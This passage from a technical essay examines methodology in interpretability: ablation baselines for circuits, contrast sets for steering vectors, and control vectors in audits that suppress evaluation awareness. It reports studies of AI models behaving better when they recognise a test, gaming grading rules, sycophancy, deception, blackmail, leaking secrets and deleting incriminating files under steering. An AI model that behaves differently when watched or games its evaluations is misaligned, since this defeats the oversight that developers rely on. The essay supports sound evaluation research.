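| Neurons, EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Li and Subramani used zero ablation in their main experiments. In a rerun, they replaced each component's output with its mean over altered versions of the target task's prompts, and the conclusions held. For heads and MLP blocks, the accuracy losses under the two ablations had a correlation of 0.97.

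The two ablations may have given the same answer because the question was an easy one. The study compared large average effects, whereas many of the pairs in the misranking experiments were close. In the two Gemma models, more than 90% of the average EAP-IG circuit consisted of MLP blocks, and removing most of a model's MLP blocks would probably damage performance on any task, whatever replaced them. The rerun also removed the same circuits, only by a different method, so it doesn't show whether a search with a different baseline would have selected the same components.

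If a proposed "deception circuit" consists of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, a drop in deception after removing it is weak evidence that the circuit is specific to deception. Researchers should also remove circuits for unrelated tasks and compare the effects on deception.

### Circuits for refusal, sycophancy and deception

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) looked for attention heads involved in both lying and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The study covered 12 open-weight models and used both zero and mean ablation on some of them. Zeroing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging facts hardly changed (69% to 70%). Pandey concludes that the heads detect that the user is wrong and make the model less likely to agree.

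The two ablations gave different results on Qwen3-8B, which agreed with the user 100% of the time before any intervention. Mean ablation of the shared heads did not change this, while zeroing them lowered agreement by 61 percentage points. Pandey attributes the lack of change under mean ablation to a ceiling effect. But a ceiling only stops the rate from rising, and it could still fall, as it did under zero ablation. Agreement also fell in Qwen but rose in Gemma, which is hard to reconcile with the heads having the same role in both models.

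Zeroing may have removed a fixed output that Qwen needed to answer normally, rather than reducing its tendency to agree. The accuracy check does not rule this out, because Qwen's accuracy at judging facts was 50% both before and after zeroing, which is what guessing would give if half the statements were true.

In two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, mean ablation of the shared heads had no clear effect on sycophancy, although patching in their clean activations shifted the models' preferences. Pandey attributes this to other components taking over in larger models. That is plausible, but the evidence from these models then does not show that the heads are necessary.

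*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) also uses both zero and mean ablation. It studies heads that push a model towards answering with a letter on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. The mean comes from open-ended questions that the model never refused, so mean ablation preserves what the heads normally output when the model complies in its own words. As a control, the study ablates random heads from the same layers.

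Another approach is to find components by patching and then test them by ablation. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) identified heads that carry the user's opinion by patching activations from a prompt without the opinion into one that included it. They then ablated the heads, which can also remove functions unrelated to the opinion. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ablating a small set of heads removed most of the sycophantic agreement and barely affected accuracy when the user gave no opinion. General damage to the model is therefore a less likely explanation for the drop in sycophancy than it is for Qwen3-8B.

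*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) uses zero ablation to look for heads specific to each of three kinds of sycophancy. It finds 26 of 96 heads that matter more for one kind, but no heads that matter more for either of the other two. Mean ablation over prompts covering all three kinds would help show whether those 26 heads respond to the kind of sycophancy or provide a fixed output that the one kind depends on.

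To study deception, *The Point of No Return* (2026) replaces the selected heads' activations with ones from honest text. One of its controls uses activations from unrelated deceptive text instead. If that reduced deception just as much, the effect would come from disrupting the heads, not from the honest content of the replacement.

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, looked for circuits for refusal and sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For refusal, they took replacement values from a run on the same harmful prompt with one direction associated with refusal removed from every layer. Most other information about the request stayed in place, so the circuit only had to restore the model's activation along that direction. A circuit with 699 of 260,956 possible connections did this with 98.8% faithfulness.

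The sycophancy experiments used two replacements. The first changed only the activation along a sycophancy direction, giving it the value it had when the model was told not to be sycophantic. For two versions of the direction, circuits with 14,656 and 16,451 connections had faithfulness scores of 77.1% and 101.3%, respectively. The second replaced all the activations with those from a run with the opposite instruction, and a circuit with 200,000 connections still scored only 82.9%. The refusal experiments did not test how the model builds up the refusal direction from a naturally harmful request rather than a harmless one. The refusal circuit may be small partly because the replacement removed so little.

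### Matching the replacement to the claim

Miller and colleagues advise researchers to decide exactly which task they expect the circuit to perform. For a refusal circuit, the choice could look like this:

| Claim | Suitable replacement for the test |
|---|---|
| The circuit produces refusals without help from the rest of the model | Zero, with a mean over varied text as a check for disruption |
| Given a request for instructions, the circuit decides whether to refuse | Mean over harmful and harmless requests for instructions |
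| The circuit responds to one detail, such as whose door it is | Resample from a prompt that differs only in that detail |
| Removing the circuit would stop the model from refusing | The same change to the circuit that someone would make in practice, with random components from the same layers as a control |

The first three tests keep the circuit and replace everything else. The last one changes only the circuit, to test what would happen if someone tampered with the model. A circuit can pass one kind of test and fail the other, for example when backup heads take over after the circuit is removed.

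The test also has to match how the researchers describe the circuit. If they define it as a set of connections, they should replace values on individual connections. If they say it works only at certain token positions, they should replace values at individual positions.

For the second claim, the averaging set must include both harmful and harmless requests. A mean over harmful requests alone would supply the information that the request is harmful, which the circuit is supposed to compute itself.

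## Choosing the two sides of a steering-vector contrast

In patching and circuit tests, analysts replace activations. In steering, they add a vector built from positive prompts, which show the concept under study, and negative prompts, which are the baseline. The usual recipe has four steps:

1. Run the model on the positive prompts and average its activations at one layer and token position.
2. Do the same for the negative prompts.
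3. Subtract the negative average from the positive one to get the steering vector v.
4. While the model answers a new prompt, add v to its activation h at that layer, multiplied by a chosen strength α, so that h becomes h + αv.

A negative scaling coefficient α steers the model away from the concept. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes an early method, Activation Addition, that computes the steering vector from a single contrast pair, and a later one, Contrastive Activation Addition, that averages over many pairs. Averaging reduces the influence of quirks in individual prompts, but any difference shared by all the pairs stays in the vector. Such differences are common, and *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, shared words, answer format and task framing.

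### What the subtraction leaves in

Suppose a layer has only three coordinates, which record how harmful a request is, how much it concerns locks, and how it is formatted. A set of harmful requests about locks has an average activation of (4, 2, 1).

| Negative set | Average activation | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| General harmless requests | (0, 0, 1) | (4, 2, 0) |
| Harmless requests about locks | (0, 2, 1) | (4, 0, 0) |

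Format cancels in both cases because the two sets share it. Topic cancels only when the harmless requests are also about locks. The cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, is

(4 × 4 + 2 × 0 + 0 × 0) / (√20 × 4) = 0.89.

Adding the vector (4, 2, 0) to the activation for a harmless question about cakes makes it look more harmful and more about locks. If the model then refuses, the researcher can't tell whether the harm component alone would have caused the refusal. The vector is also a poor detector of harm, because a locksmith's question scores higher on it than a question about cakes even when both are harmless.

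Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) measured how much a topic imbalance harms steering in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. For ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, they built two datasets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other drew about 90% of its examples from one topic cluster. The vector from the skewed data had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, so topic made up about 72% of its squared length. Steering was scored from 0 to 2 on a combination of concept expression, relevance and fluency. The skew lowered the score by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic component from the vector raised the score to 0.583, which is good evidence that topic caused the loss.

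That repair requires knowing what the confound is, but Xenos and colleagues propose a method that doesn't. It keeps the directions along which examples of the target concept vary more than examples of other concepts, and it reached 0.543 on the skewed data. However, it detects a confound by its variation among the other concepts' examples, so it would probably keep one that appears only in the target's examples.

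### When the two sides match too closely

Matching can also weaken the signal. Suppose the harmless lock questions include several that the model represents as suspicious, such as how burglars open a certain kind of lock. Their average might be (3, 2, 1), which gives a vector of (1, 0, 0). This vector still points in the right direction, but it is only a quarter as long as the one from the original matched set, so small accidental differences between the two sets distort it more. If the sets also differed by 0.5 in format, the vector would be (1, 0, 0.5), whose cosine similarity with pure harm is 0.89. The researcher would have avoided the topic confound but ended up with an error of the same size. With the original matched set, the same difference in format would give (4, 0, 0.5) and a similarity of 0.99. Rescaling the vector to a standard length, as researchers often do, doesn't help because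 it enlarges the error along with the signal.

Matching the two sets closely can also remove part of the concept, just as comparing a prompt with its counterfactual hides whatever the two share. If both sets are about explosives, the vector leaves out any harmfulness the model associates with the topic itself.

### Emotion vectors and the average of many concepts

Researchers can use the average of many related concepts as the reference instead of one neutral set. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic for 171 emotion words in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. For each emotion, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories about a character who feels it, 12 on each of 100 topics. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for one emotion and subtracted the mean across all the emotions. From the resulting vectors, they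 then removed the main directions of variation in a set of emotionally neutral transcripts, enough to account for half the variance. Their qualitative findings held without this last step.

Every emotion has stories on the same topics, so topic should largely cancel, as should anything else the stories share, including the fact that someone is having a strong feeling. The "calm" vector therefore represents calm compared with the average emotion on the list, rather than with unemotional text, so it depends on which emotions are listed. Suppose a list has one pleasant emotion scored +1, one neutral emotion scored 0 and three unpleasant ones scored −1. Subtracting the mean of −0.4 moves the neutral emotion to +0.4, so its vector points slightly towards pleasantness.

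Sofroniew and colleagues checked the vectors on much narrower contrasts than the ones that produced them. In one prompt, a user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. Changing the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams raised the activation along the "terrified" vector in later layers. Hardly anything else in the text changed, so a quirk of the stories is an unlikely explanation. The team still expects some confounds from the stories. These would matter for safety because the team reports that the emotion representations influence how often the model blackmails someone, flatters users or games a task's scoring.

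On AxBench, Xenos and colleagues found that an average over many concepts was a better reference for steering than a single neutral set in all three models they tested. With their full method, adding five to ten other concepts brought most of the benefit. Performance peaked at 20 concepts and was lower at 50.

### How reliably the vectors steer

A balanced contrast does not guarantee that steering will work. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering vectors on two chat models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, using 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about traits such as sycophancy. For each question, they measured how steering strength affected the logit difference between the answer that shows the trait and the answer that doesn't. In many of the datasets that were hardest to steer, the vector shifted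 this difference the wrong way on almost half the questions. Earlier studies had mostly reported averages, which can look good even when this happens.

They had randomised whether the trait's answer was labelled A or B, so the labels should have cancelled in the subtraction. Yet steering often worked better when the answer had one label rather than the other, and the better label varied between datasets. Even if balancing keeps a feature out of the vector, the vector's effect can still depend on that feature in the prompts it is applied to.

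Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven ways of writing the contrasting prompts on 36 similar datasets. Some prompts included the answer, some instructed the model to show or avoid the trait, some gave five examples, and others combined these. Steering vectors from all seven increased the trait on average, and none was clearly best. Steering reduced the trait on about a third of test questions, with rates from 3% to 50% for individual datasets.

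The vectors themselves were often very different. For the same trait and questions, the cosine similarity between vectors from two prompt types ranged from 0.07, almost perpendicular, to 0.86. Chance doesn't explain these differences, because with 200 to 500 examples, vectors from repeated samples of a single prompt type had similarities above 0.99. A researcher who tried only one prompt type would therefore get a very stable vector and no sign that another reasonable contrast gives a different direction. The study covers one older model and only multiple-choice questions, so the range may differ for current chatbots writing free text.

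Braun and colleagues also found that steering worked better when the differences within individual contrast pairs pointed in similar directions. Researchers can measure this agreement before steering, and a low value warns that steering may work poorly. But high agreement doesn't rule out a consistent confound. In the lock example, agreement would be perfect if every pair differed by exactly (4, 2, 0).

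### Different vectors with the same effect

One way to choose between contrasts would be to keep the vector that steers best. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can't single out the right vector. For weak steering, the change in the output logits is approximately

change in logits ≈ αJv,

where J is a matrix of how fast each logit changes with each coordinate of the activation. Suppose there is some other vector v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0. Then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so steering with v + v₀ has the same effect as steering with v. Any multiple of v₀ would do as well, which gives infinitely many equivalent vectors.

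If later layers used only the harm coordinate in the lock example, steering with (4, 2, 0) or (4, 0, 0) would change the output by the same amount, so a steering test would show no difference between the careless baseline and the careful one.

The proof assumes that the model's functions are smooth enough for the approximation, that the prompts are varied enough to reveal the trait, and that steering can affect the output. It also requires J to have directions with no effect. Because J differs from prompt to prompt, two vectors are fully equivalent only if the direction in which they differ has no effect on any prompt. The proof doesn't establish that such directions exist.

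To estimate how many there are, Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how activations varied over 200 prompts. They found meaningful variation along only 57 to 63 of 4,096 directions in a Llama model and 116 to 139 of 2,048 in a Qwen model. But 200 prompts can show variation along at most 199 directions, and steering along a direction in which activations vary little may still affect the output. They acknowledge that they did not verify the link between how much activations vary along a direction and whether steering along it affects the output.

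They also tested the idea by steering for five traits, including formality and truthfulness, and adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector. On average, this made a negligible difference to classifier scores of the resulting text. But the added vector moved the logits 54% to 84% as far as steering itself had in Llama, and 85% to 105% as far in Qwen, so these directions do affect the model's output. The experiment does support the weaker claim that a trait score may fail to distinguish vectors that change the model in quite different ways.

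### Harmful requests or refused requests

Several papers build a "refusal direction" and say they follow a 2024 method by Andy Arditi and colleagues, but they use two different contrasts. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) subtracts the average over 450 harmless prompts from the average over 450 harmful ones. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, subtracts requests the model complies with from requests it refuses. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, likewise subtract prompts a model consistently answers from prompts it consistently refuses. Because the models they study reason in writing before replying, they build one version of the direction from the end of the prompt and another from the reasoning.

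An invented example with two coordinates, harm and refusal, shows what each contrast captures. A harmful request adds 4 to the harm coordinate, and an upcoming refusal adds 3 to the refusal coordinate. The model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and 5 of 100 harmless ones.

| Contrast | Vector (harm, refusal) |
|---|---|
| All harmful minus all harmless | (4, 2.55) |
| All refused minus all answered | (3.41, 3) |
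| Refused harmful minus answered harmful | (0, 3) |
| Answered harmful minus answered harmless | (4, 0) |

The vectors in the top two rows have a cosine similarity of 0.99, and both mix harm with refusal, because this model refuses most harmful requests and few harmless ones. Separating the two concepts requires uncommon cases, such as harmful requests that the model answers. These are hard to collect for a well-trained model, and they may be unusual in other ways, which would introduce new confounds.

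Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in real models. Steering along the harmfulness direction could lead a model to treat harmless instructions as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgement of harm. Zhao and colleagues note that researchers often assume the refusal direction also represents harmfulness and use it to predict harm. A monitor built that way could miss a request that the model represents as harmful but is about to answer.

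Reblitz-Richardson helps address the topic confound by applying the same contrast to OLMo-3 before its chat training. The resulting direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the final refusal direction. The model's representation of moral content changed much less, with a similarity of 0.757 before and after fine-tuning. If the refusal direction mostly reflected the subjects of the prompts, the earlier model should have had a more similar direction, since it had already learned about those subjects. This argument isn't conclusive, because training may also have changed how the model represents subjects at the token where the direction is measured.

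### Several refusal directions

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm, such as lacking an ability or getting a request too vague to answer. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) built a separate direction for each of 11 categories, using 32 prompts that call for non-compliance and 32 harmless ones. In Gemma-2-9B-it, the similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular.

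Ten of the categories used the same pool of harmless prompts, so differences between their directions come from the other side of the contrast. But sharing a pool also makes the directions look more alike. Suppose two kinds of refused prompt have perpendicular averages, (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0), and the harmless pool averages (0, 0, 2). Subtracting the pool gives (3, 0, −2) and (0, 3, −2), which have a cosine similarity of 0.31. Some of the reported similarity could come from the shared pool, in which case the kinds of refusal are even more distinct than they appear.

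The model refused at nearly the same rate whichever direction was used to steer it, and Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions all work like one control knob. Their main comparison is a weak test of that conclusion, because at the strength they used for Gemma, every direction made the model refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and 93% of harmless ones, which left little room for differences. At moderate strengths, the safety-related directions raised refusals faster than the others. The wording of the replies differed more clearly. The direction for requests that treat the model as human produced replies about being an AI, while the one for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

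The categories also differ in subject matter, so Joad and colleagues labelled the topic of each prompt. Every category covered many topics, and politics and law appeared in all 11. This rules out the explanation that each category has its own single topic, but the proportions of topics could still differ enough between categories to affect the directions.

They then rewrote prompts to invite a different kind of refusal on the same topic, and rebuilt the directions. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, steering raised refusals citing its abilities or nature from 6 to 26 of 50. Two other rewrites of safety prompts had no such effect, and three rewrites meant to invite safety refusals raised them from 26 to between 30 and 33. These figures all compare the steered model with the unsteered one. Comparing it with a model steered by the original prompts' direction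 would be better, because that would show how much of each change came from the rewriting.

### The grader experiment

Even a contrast that looks narrow can be hard to interpret, as a 2026 experiment on Qwen3.6-27B shows. The researchers wrote 270 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair gave the model the same task, but one said a script would check the answer and the other said a person would read and rate it. The researchers subtracted the average activation for the human-grader prompts from the average for the automated-grader prompts, then added the resulting vector at one layer while the model worked on unrelated tests.

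Steering towards the automated grader made the model worse in many ways. In fictional workplace scenarios, it more often caused a person's death or leaked company secrets. It sought more power and did more physical harm in text-based games, gave more knowingly false answers, and seemed less agreeable. On 100 coding tasks where the solution was accidentally available in the project's history, it looked in that history in 15 attempts, compared with 11 without steering and 6 when steered towards the human grader. However, it was less deceptive in the games and behaved slightly better in a blackmail scenario.

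A subtraction has two sides, so the vector could have worked by adding an automated grader or by taking away a human one. To find out which, the researchers added a third condition with no statement about grading. If A, H and N are the average activations for the automated grader, the human grader and no statement, then

A − H = (A − N) − (H − N).

In the workplace scenarios, adding H − N improved the model's behaviour, but subtracting it did not make the behaviour worse. The researchers inferred that the harm came mostly from the automated side. Results in the games were less clear.

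The inference is reasonable but incomplete. A − N and H − N had similar lengths and a cosine similarity of about 0.8, so they share a large component, probably the information that something will grade the answer. That component cancels in A − H. But subtracting H − N steers the model away from both the idea of being graded and the idea of a human grader, and the first change could offset the second. Steering with A − N would test the effect of an automated grader more directly.

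Another researcher pointed out that the prompts confounded the grader with the criterion, because the script checked whether an answer was correct while the person judged its overall quality. The researcher wrote prompts for all four combinations on 48 tasks and built one vector for the grader and one for the criterion. Both resembled the original vector, with similarities of 0.661 and 0.757. The researcher then removed what the two vectors had in common and steered with each separately.

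The table lists the results of steering towards the human or quality side before those of steering towards the automated or correctness side. The last column is from a test of whether a model games a stated grading rule, and a larger number means more gaming.

| Vector | Causing a death | Leaking secrets | Gaming the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.14 / 0.84 | 0.34 / 0.92 | 5 / 32 |
| Grader only | 0.32 / 0.74 | 0.82 / 0.90 | 8 / 30 |
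| Criterion only | 0.22 / 0.92 | 0.38 / 0.92 | 11 / 16 |
| Random, same length | 0.54 / 0.36 | 0.94 / 0.48 | 17 / 14 |

The grader accounts for most of the effect on gaming, while the criterion has the larger effect on both workplace scenarios. The vector's original label, "automated grader", therefore describes only part of what it does. Personality scores also differ between the two vectors. The power-seeking score was 19 without steering, 42 with the grader vector and 13 with the criterion vector.

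The leaking results need the most caution, because the random vector changed the rate by 0.46, compared with 0.58 for the original vector. In the scenario involving a death, the random vector changed the rate by 0.18, compared with 0.42 for the grader and 0.70 for the criterion. These larger gaps are stronger evidence of a real effect, although a single random vector gives only a rough idea of how much an arbitrary direction can change the rate.

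## Choosing control vectors when evaluation awareness is suppressed

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than it would with real users. Developers can try to suppress this recognition by building a steering vector that contrasts prompts that indicate a test with prompts that don't, then subtracting it while the model takes the test. If the model now misbehaves more often, they infer that evaluation awareness had been reducing its misbehaviour.

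The same result has other explanations. Steering with any vector may disrupt the model enough to change its behaviour. The vector may also encode something besides evaluation awareness, such as general caution, and removing caution would increase misbehaviour even in a model with no evaluation awareness.

Researchers check for disruption from steering itself by repeating the experiment with control vectors, which are meant not to contain the concept under test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of scenarios without steering, 16% with the evaluation vector subtracted and 13% with a control vector subtracted. The control vector produces a 9-point rise, so most of the 12-point rise from the evaluation vector probably has nothing to do with the model's awareness of being tested.

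### From random features to unrelated sentences

Anthropic's audits began with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The main test used 100 artificial scenarios designed to elicit wrongdoing from a model, such as deleting evidence against itself. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 did nothing wrong in any of them, but its responses mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time.

Anthropic inhibited 14 vectors, one at a time. Four came from pairs of short prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The other ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many directions, which researchers can often match to a concept. The features' labels included "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream".

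All 14 vectors made the model remark less often on being tested. Some also led to misaligned actions, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, took misaligned actions in about 11% without any steering. Ten randomly chosen control features, scaled to the same length as the other features, reduced the remarks by less and caused no misaligned actions.

These controls are a fair comparison for the ten features but not for the four contrast vectors. Anthropic multiplied all the contrast vectors by one constant and did not standardise their lengths, so a contrast vector could have had a larger effect just because it was longer. In one scenario, inhibiting a contrast vector led the model to delete incriminating files without reasoning about whether it should. Anthropic suggests that the model may have started taking every available action without considering the ethics,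 or that steering had degraded its reasoning.

The effect also varied between tests. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, inhibiting the vectors raised the number of misaligned actions from zero to one or a few. In scenarios about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero. Inhibition had a stronger effect on an earlier training version of Sonnet 4.5, which in some cases misbehaved more than Sonnet 4 had. Anthropic takes this as a sign that later training improved the model's behaviour in ways that did not depend on evaluation awareness.

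Anthropic acknowledges that its vectors might mix evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour. It considers this less likely because the contrasting sentences don't mention good or bad conduct. This is only partly reassuring, because the prompts in the grader experiment didn't mention conduct either, and an unintended difference in grading criteria still affected behaviour.

One piece of evidence involves no steering, so it avoids the problem of disruption. Anthropic took 1,000 responses from the earlier version of the model and measured how active four of the features were in each. Among responses that didn't mention testing, their activity weakly predicted which ones were misaligned. This suggests that the features play some part in how the model normally works, but a correlation can't show that they cause the good behaviour.

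In the November 2025 audit of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic steered at the middle layer, with a strength of 0.25 times the average activation length there. Inhibiting the evaluation vectors modestly increased misalignment in automated audits, where another model sets up scenarios and tries to draw out bad behaviour. Inhibiting random features had a similar but weaker effect. Anthropic concluded that some of the increase, but probably not all of it, came from pushing the model off-distribution.

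On a test of whether the model would help deceive a user, several evaluation vectors made Opus 4.5 behave worse and others made it behave better, but random features sometimes changed the score by as much. Blackmail rose slightly with some evaluation vectors but not with random features. An auditor who compared the steered model only with the unsteered one would have attributed all of the evaluation vectors' effects to evaluation awareness.

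### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic used four contrasts that it had already tried on Opus 4.5.

| Contrast | Testing side | Other side |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation Awareness | Average over various system prompts that indicate an evaluation | The same for prompts that indicate no evaluation |
| Evaluation Awareness (HA) | The same system prompts, followed by a generic user message | The same |
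| Testing vs. Conversation | "The Assistant is an AI undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user." | "The Assistant is an AI having a conversation with a user." |
| Fiction vs. Real | "The following is a fictional scenario." | "The following is a real scenario." |

(A system prompt is a set of instructions that a model receives before the conversation starts.)

Anthropic used a new kind of control, replacing random features with contrasts between unrelated sentences, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". These controls go through the same steps as the evaluation vectors, so they match them more closely than random features do. Anthropic used "several" of these controls but did not give the number.

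Anthropic now applied the steering at every layer. It scaled each set of vectors so that a strength of 1.0 matched the average activation length in the middle layer, then used a strength of 0.1, which was roughly the highest strength that didn't make the model's output strange. This steering is not necessarily weaker than the 0.25 used for Opus 4.5, because its effects can accumulate across layers.

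This scaling preserves differences in length between layers, so a control can match an evaluation vector's length in the middle of the model but not elsewhere. Suppose the evaluation vector has lengths of 5, 10 and 30 in an early, a middle and a late layer, and the control has lengths of 5, 10 and 15. Both get the same scaling, so the evaluation vector still changes the late layer's activations by twice as much as the control does.

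In the automated audits, only inhibiting the Testing vs. Conversation vector clearly raised misbehaviour, and it also reduced remarks about being tested. The other three vectors and the controls had much smaller effects on both. With this vector inhibited, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more than Opus 4.5 did without steering, but less than Sonnet 4.5. Cooperation with human misuse and with harmful system prompts increased most, while power-seeking and unprompted deception of users rose less.

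Steering made little difference on the other measures. Rates of blackmail, framing someone for a crime, sabotaging research, sycophancy and cooperation with deceiving users stayed near zero in every condition. Scores on a biology test did not change, so Anthropic found no sign that the model was hiding what it knew.

Anthropic gives two possible interpretations of the increase in misuse. The model might cooperate with misuse more often in real use than its test results suggest. Alternatively, considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse. It would then be just as cautious with a suspicious request from a real user, and steering would remove a safeguard that the released model still has.

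Subtracting the Testing vs. Conversation vector might also make the model more cooperative in general, because it pushes the model away from testing and towards an ordinary conversation with a user, where it is normally helpful. This would fit the results, since the largest increases were in cooperation. A control vector built from sentences about trains can't rule this explanation out, because neither side of its contrast describes an assistant.

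The near-zero results are also hard to interpret because steering may not have removed the awareness. To check this in the blackmail scenario, Anthropic sampled 50 tokens from each response and used an activation oracle, a tool that describes activations in words, on each token. A response counted as showing unspoken awareness if any of the descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about being evaluated. Steering nearly eliminated spoken awareness, but unspoken awareness remained fairly common despite a substantial drop.

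That measure needs its own baseline. If the oracle wrongly mentioned evaluation for 2% of tokens, it would flag 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%, of responses from a model with no awareness. The drop under steering is still informative because the counting rule didn't change. But the remaining rate could be real awareness or false alarms, and running the oracle on ordinary conversations would help tell them apart.

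### A control vector about bookshelves

Anthropic steered against evaluation awareness again when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. By then, researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute could try the method themselves on GLM-5, an open-weights model released in February 2026. They applied the Opus 4.6 procedure to a scenario that gives the model an opportunity to commit blackmail, and tested its mathematics and tool use to check that steering had not damaged its general abilities.

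One of the UK AISI team's control vectors came from two sentences about placing a book on the bottom or the top shelf. *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* (Smith, 2026), a machine-written news summary of the team's post, reports that this vector changed the rate of blackmail about as much as an evaluation-awareness vector did. The model usually resorted to blackmail when steered towards the bottom shelf, but never when steered towards the top shelf, where it often remarked that it was being evaluated.

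If the summary is accurate, averaging over controls can hide their effects. Suppose the bookshelf vector raises blackmail by 30 percentage points in one direction and lowers it by 30 in the other. The average change is zero, so a chart of the average alone would make the control look harmless. Because the choice of which shelf counts as positive is arbitrary, researchers should test every control in both directions and report each result.

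The remarks about evaluation also raise the possibility that the bookshelf vector, which was meant to exclude evaluation awareness, might by chance point partly along a direction that GLM-5 uses for it. Computing the cosine similarity between the control and evaluation vectors would help to check this without further runs of the model.

Smith also reports that effects did not always grow with steering strength, and that a vector could reduce remarks about evaluation while also reducing misbehaviour among the responses without such remarks. That sounds like evidence against the idea that awareness restrains the model, but a change in which responses fall into the group could produce it. In this invented example, steering changes what the model mentions and nothing else:

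| | Responses that mention a test | Responses that don't | Blackmail among those that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without steering | 60, none with blackmail | 40, of which 20 with blackmail | 50% |
| With steering | 20, none with blackmail | 80, of which 20 with blackmail | 25% |

Forty well-behaved responses moved into the second group and halved its blackmail rate, although the total number of blackmail attempts stayed at 20. Computing the rate over all responses avoids this problem.

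The team still believes Anthropic's experiments are probably detecting real gaming of evaluations, but says more work is needed before anyone can be confident in the results. It also tried vectors that make a test seem to measure something else, such as capability instead of safety, without hiding that it is a test. In preliminary results, these seemed at least as effective as suppressing awareness.

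The summary goes further and advises developers to rely less on unrelated controls because they are not neutral. This seems wrong, because a control shows how much behaviour changes when the concept under test is not involved, and an auditor needs to know if that change is large. The bookshelf result is a reason to use many such controls and examine how much their effects vary. The result is also limited to one model and one scenario. In Claude Opus 4.6, blackmail stayed near zero under every vector, including the controls.

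### Three controls or fifty

Suppose subtracting an evaluation vector raises the misbehaviour rate from 10% to 30%, while three control vectors change it by +5, −4 and +2 points. Three controls are too few to establish that the evaluation vector's effect is unusual, even though it is much larger than theirs.

If it were just another arbitrary vector, it would have the same chance as each control of producing the largest rise. With three controls, that chance is one in four. In general, with B controls, of which k do at least as well as the vector under test, the p-value is

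p = (k + 1) / (B + 1).

With three controls, p can't go below 0.25, however large the effect. With fifty, it can go as low as 1/51, or about 0.02.

Suppose instead that one arbitrary vector in ten raises misbehaviour by 20 points or more. A sample of three controls would include no such vector 73% of the time (0.9³), and a sample of fifty about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰).

| | 3 controls | 50 controls |
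|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible p-value | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Chance of seeing no effect as large, if 10% of arbitrary vectors have one | 73% | 0.5% |
| Largest share of arbitrary vectors that could have such an effect, if no control does (95% confidence) | 63% | 5.8% |

Reporting only the best of several evaluation vectors weakens the evidence. If four evaluation vectors and three controls were all arbitrary, one of the four evaluation vectors would have the largest effect 57% of the time (4 out of 7). With fifty controls, this would happen 7% of the time (4 out of 54). The Opus 4.6 audit tested four evaluation vectors and found one with a clear effect, so how surprising that result is depends on the number of controls.

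For Sonnet 4.5, the 8–9% rate was the highest of 14, which is weak evidence when compared with only ten controls. The overall pattern is more informative. If chosen features were no more likely than random ones to cause misaligned actions, and five of the 20 chosen and random features did, all five would be among the ten chosen features only 1.6% of the time.

Fifty controls might be enough, but only if they are the right kind. Fifty sentences about trains could all push the model in much the same direction and so count for little more than one. Each control also needs enough runs. With 50 runs per vector, a true rate of 10% will often be measured as anywhere from 6% to 14%, and this noise adds to the real differences between vectors.

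### Which kind of control

The easiest control to make is Gaussian noise, a vector of random numbers scaled to the same length as the steering vector. Anthropic used random features as controls, and then unrelated contrasts. Another option is to keep the pairs of prompts that produced the steering vector, choose at random which side of each pair to subtract from the other, and average the results. This sign-randomised control uses the same text as the original vector but should lose whatever consistently distinguishes the two sides.

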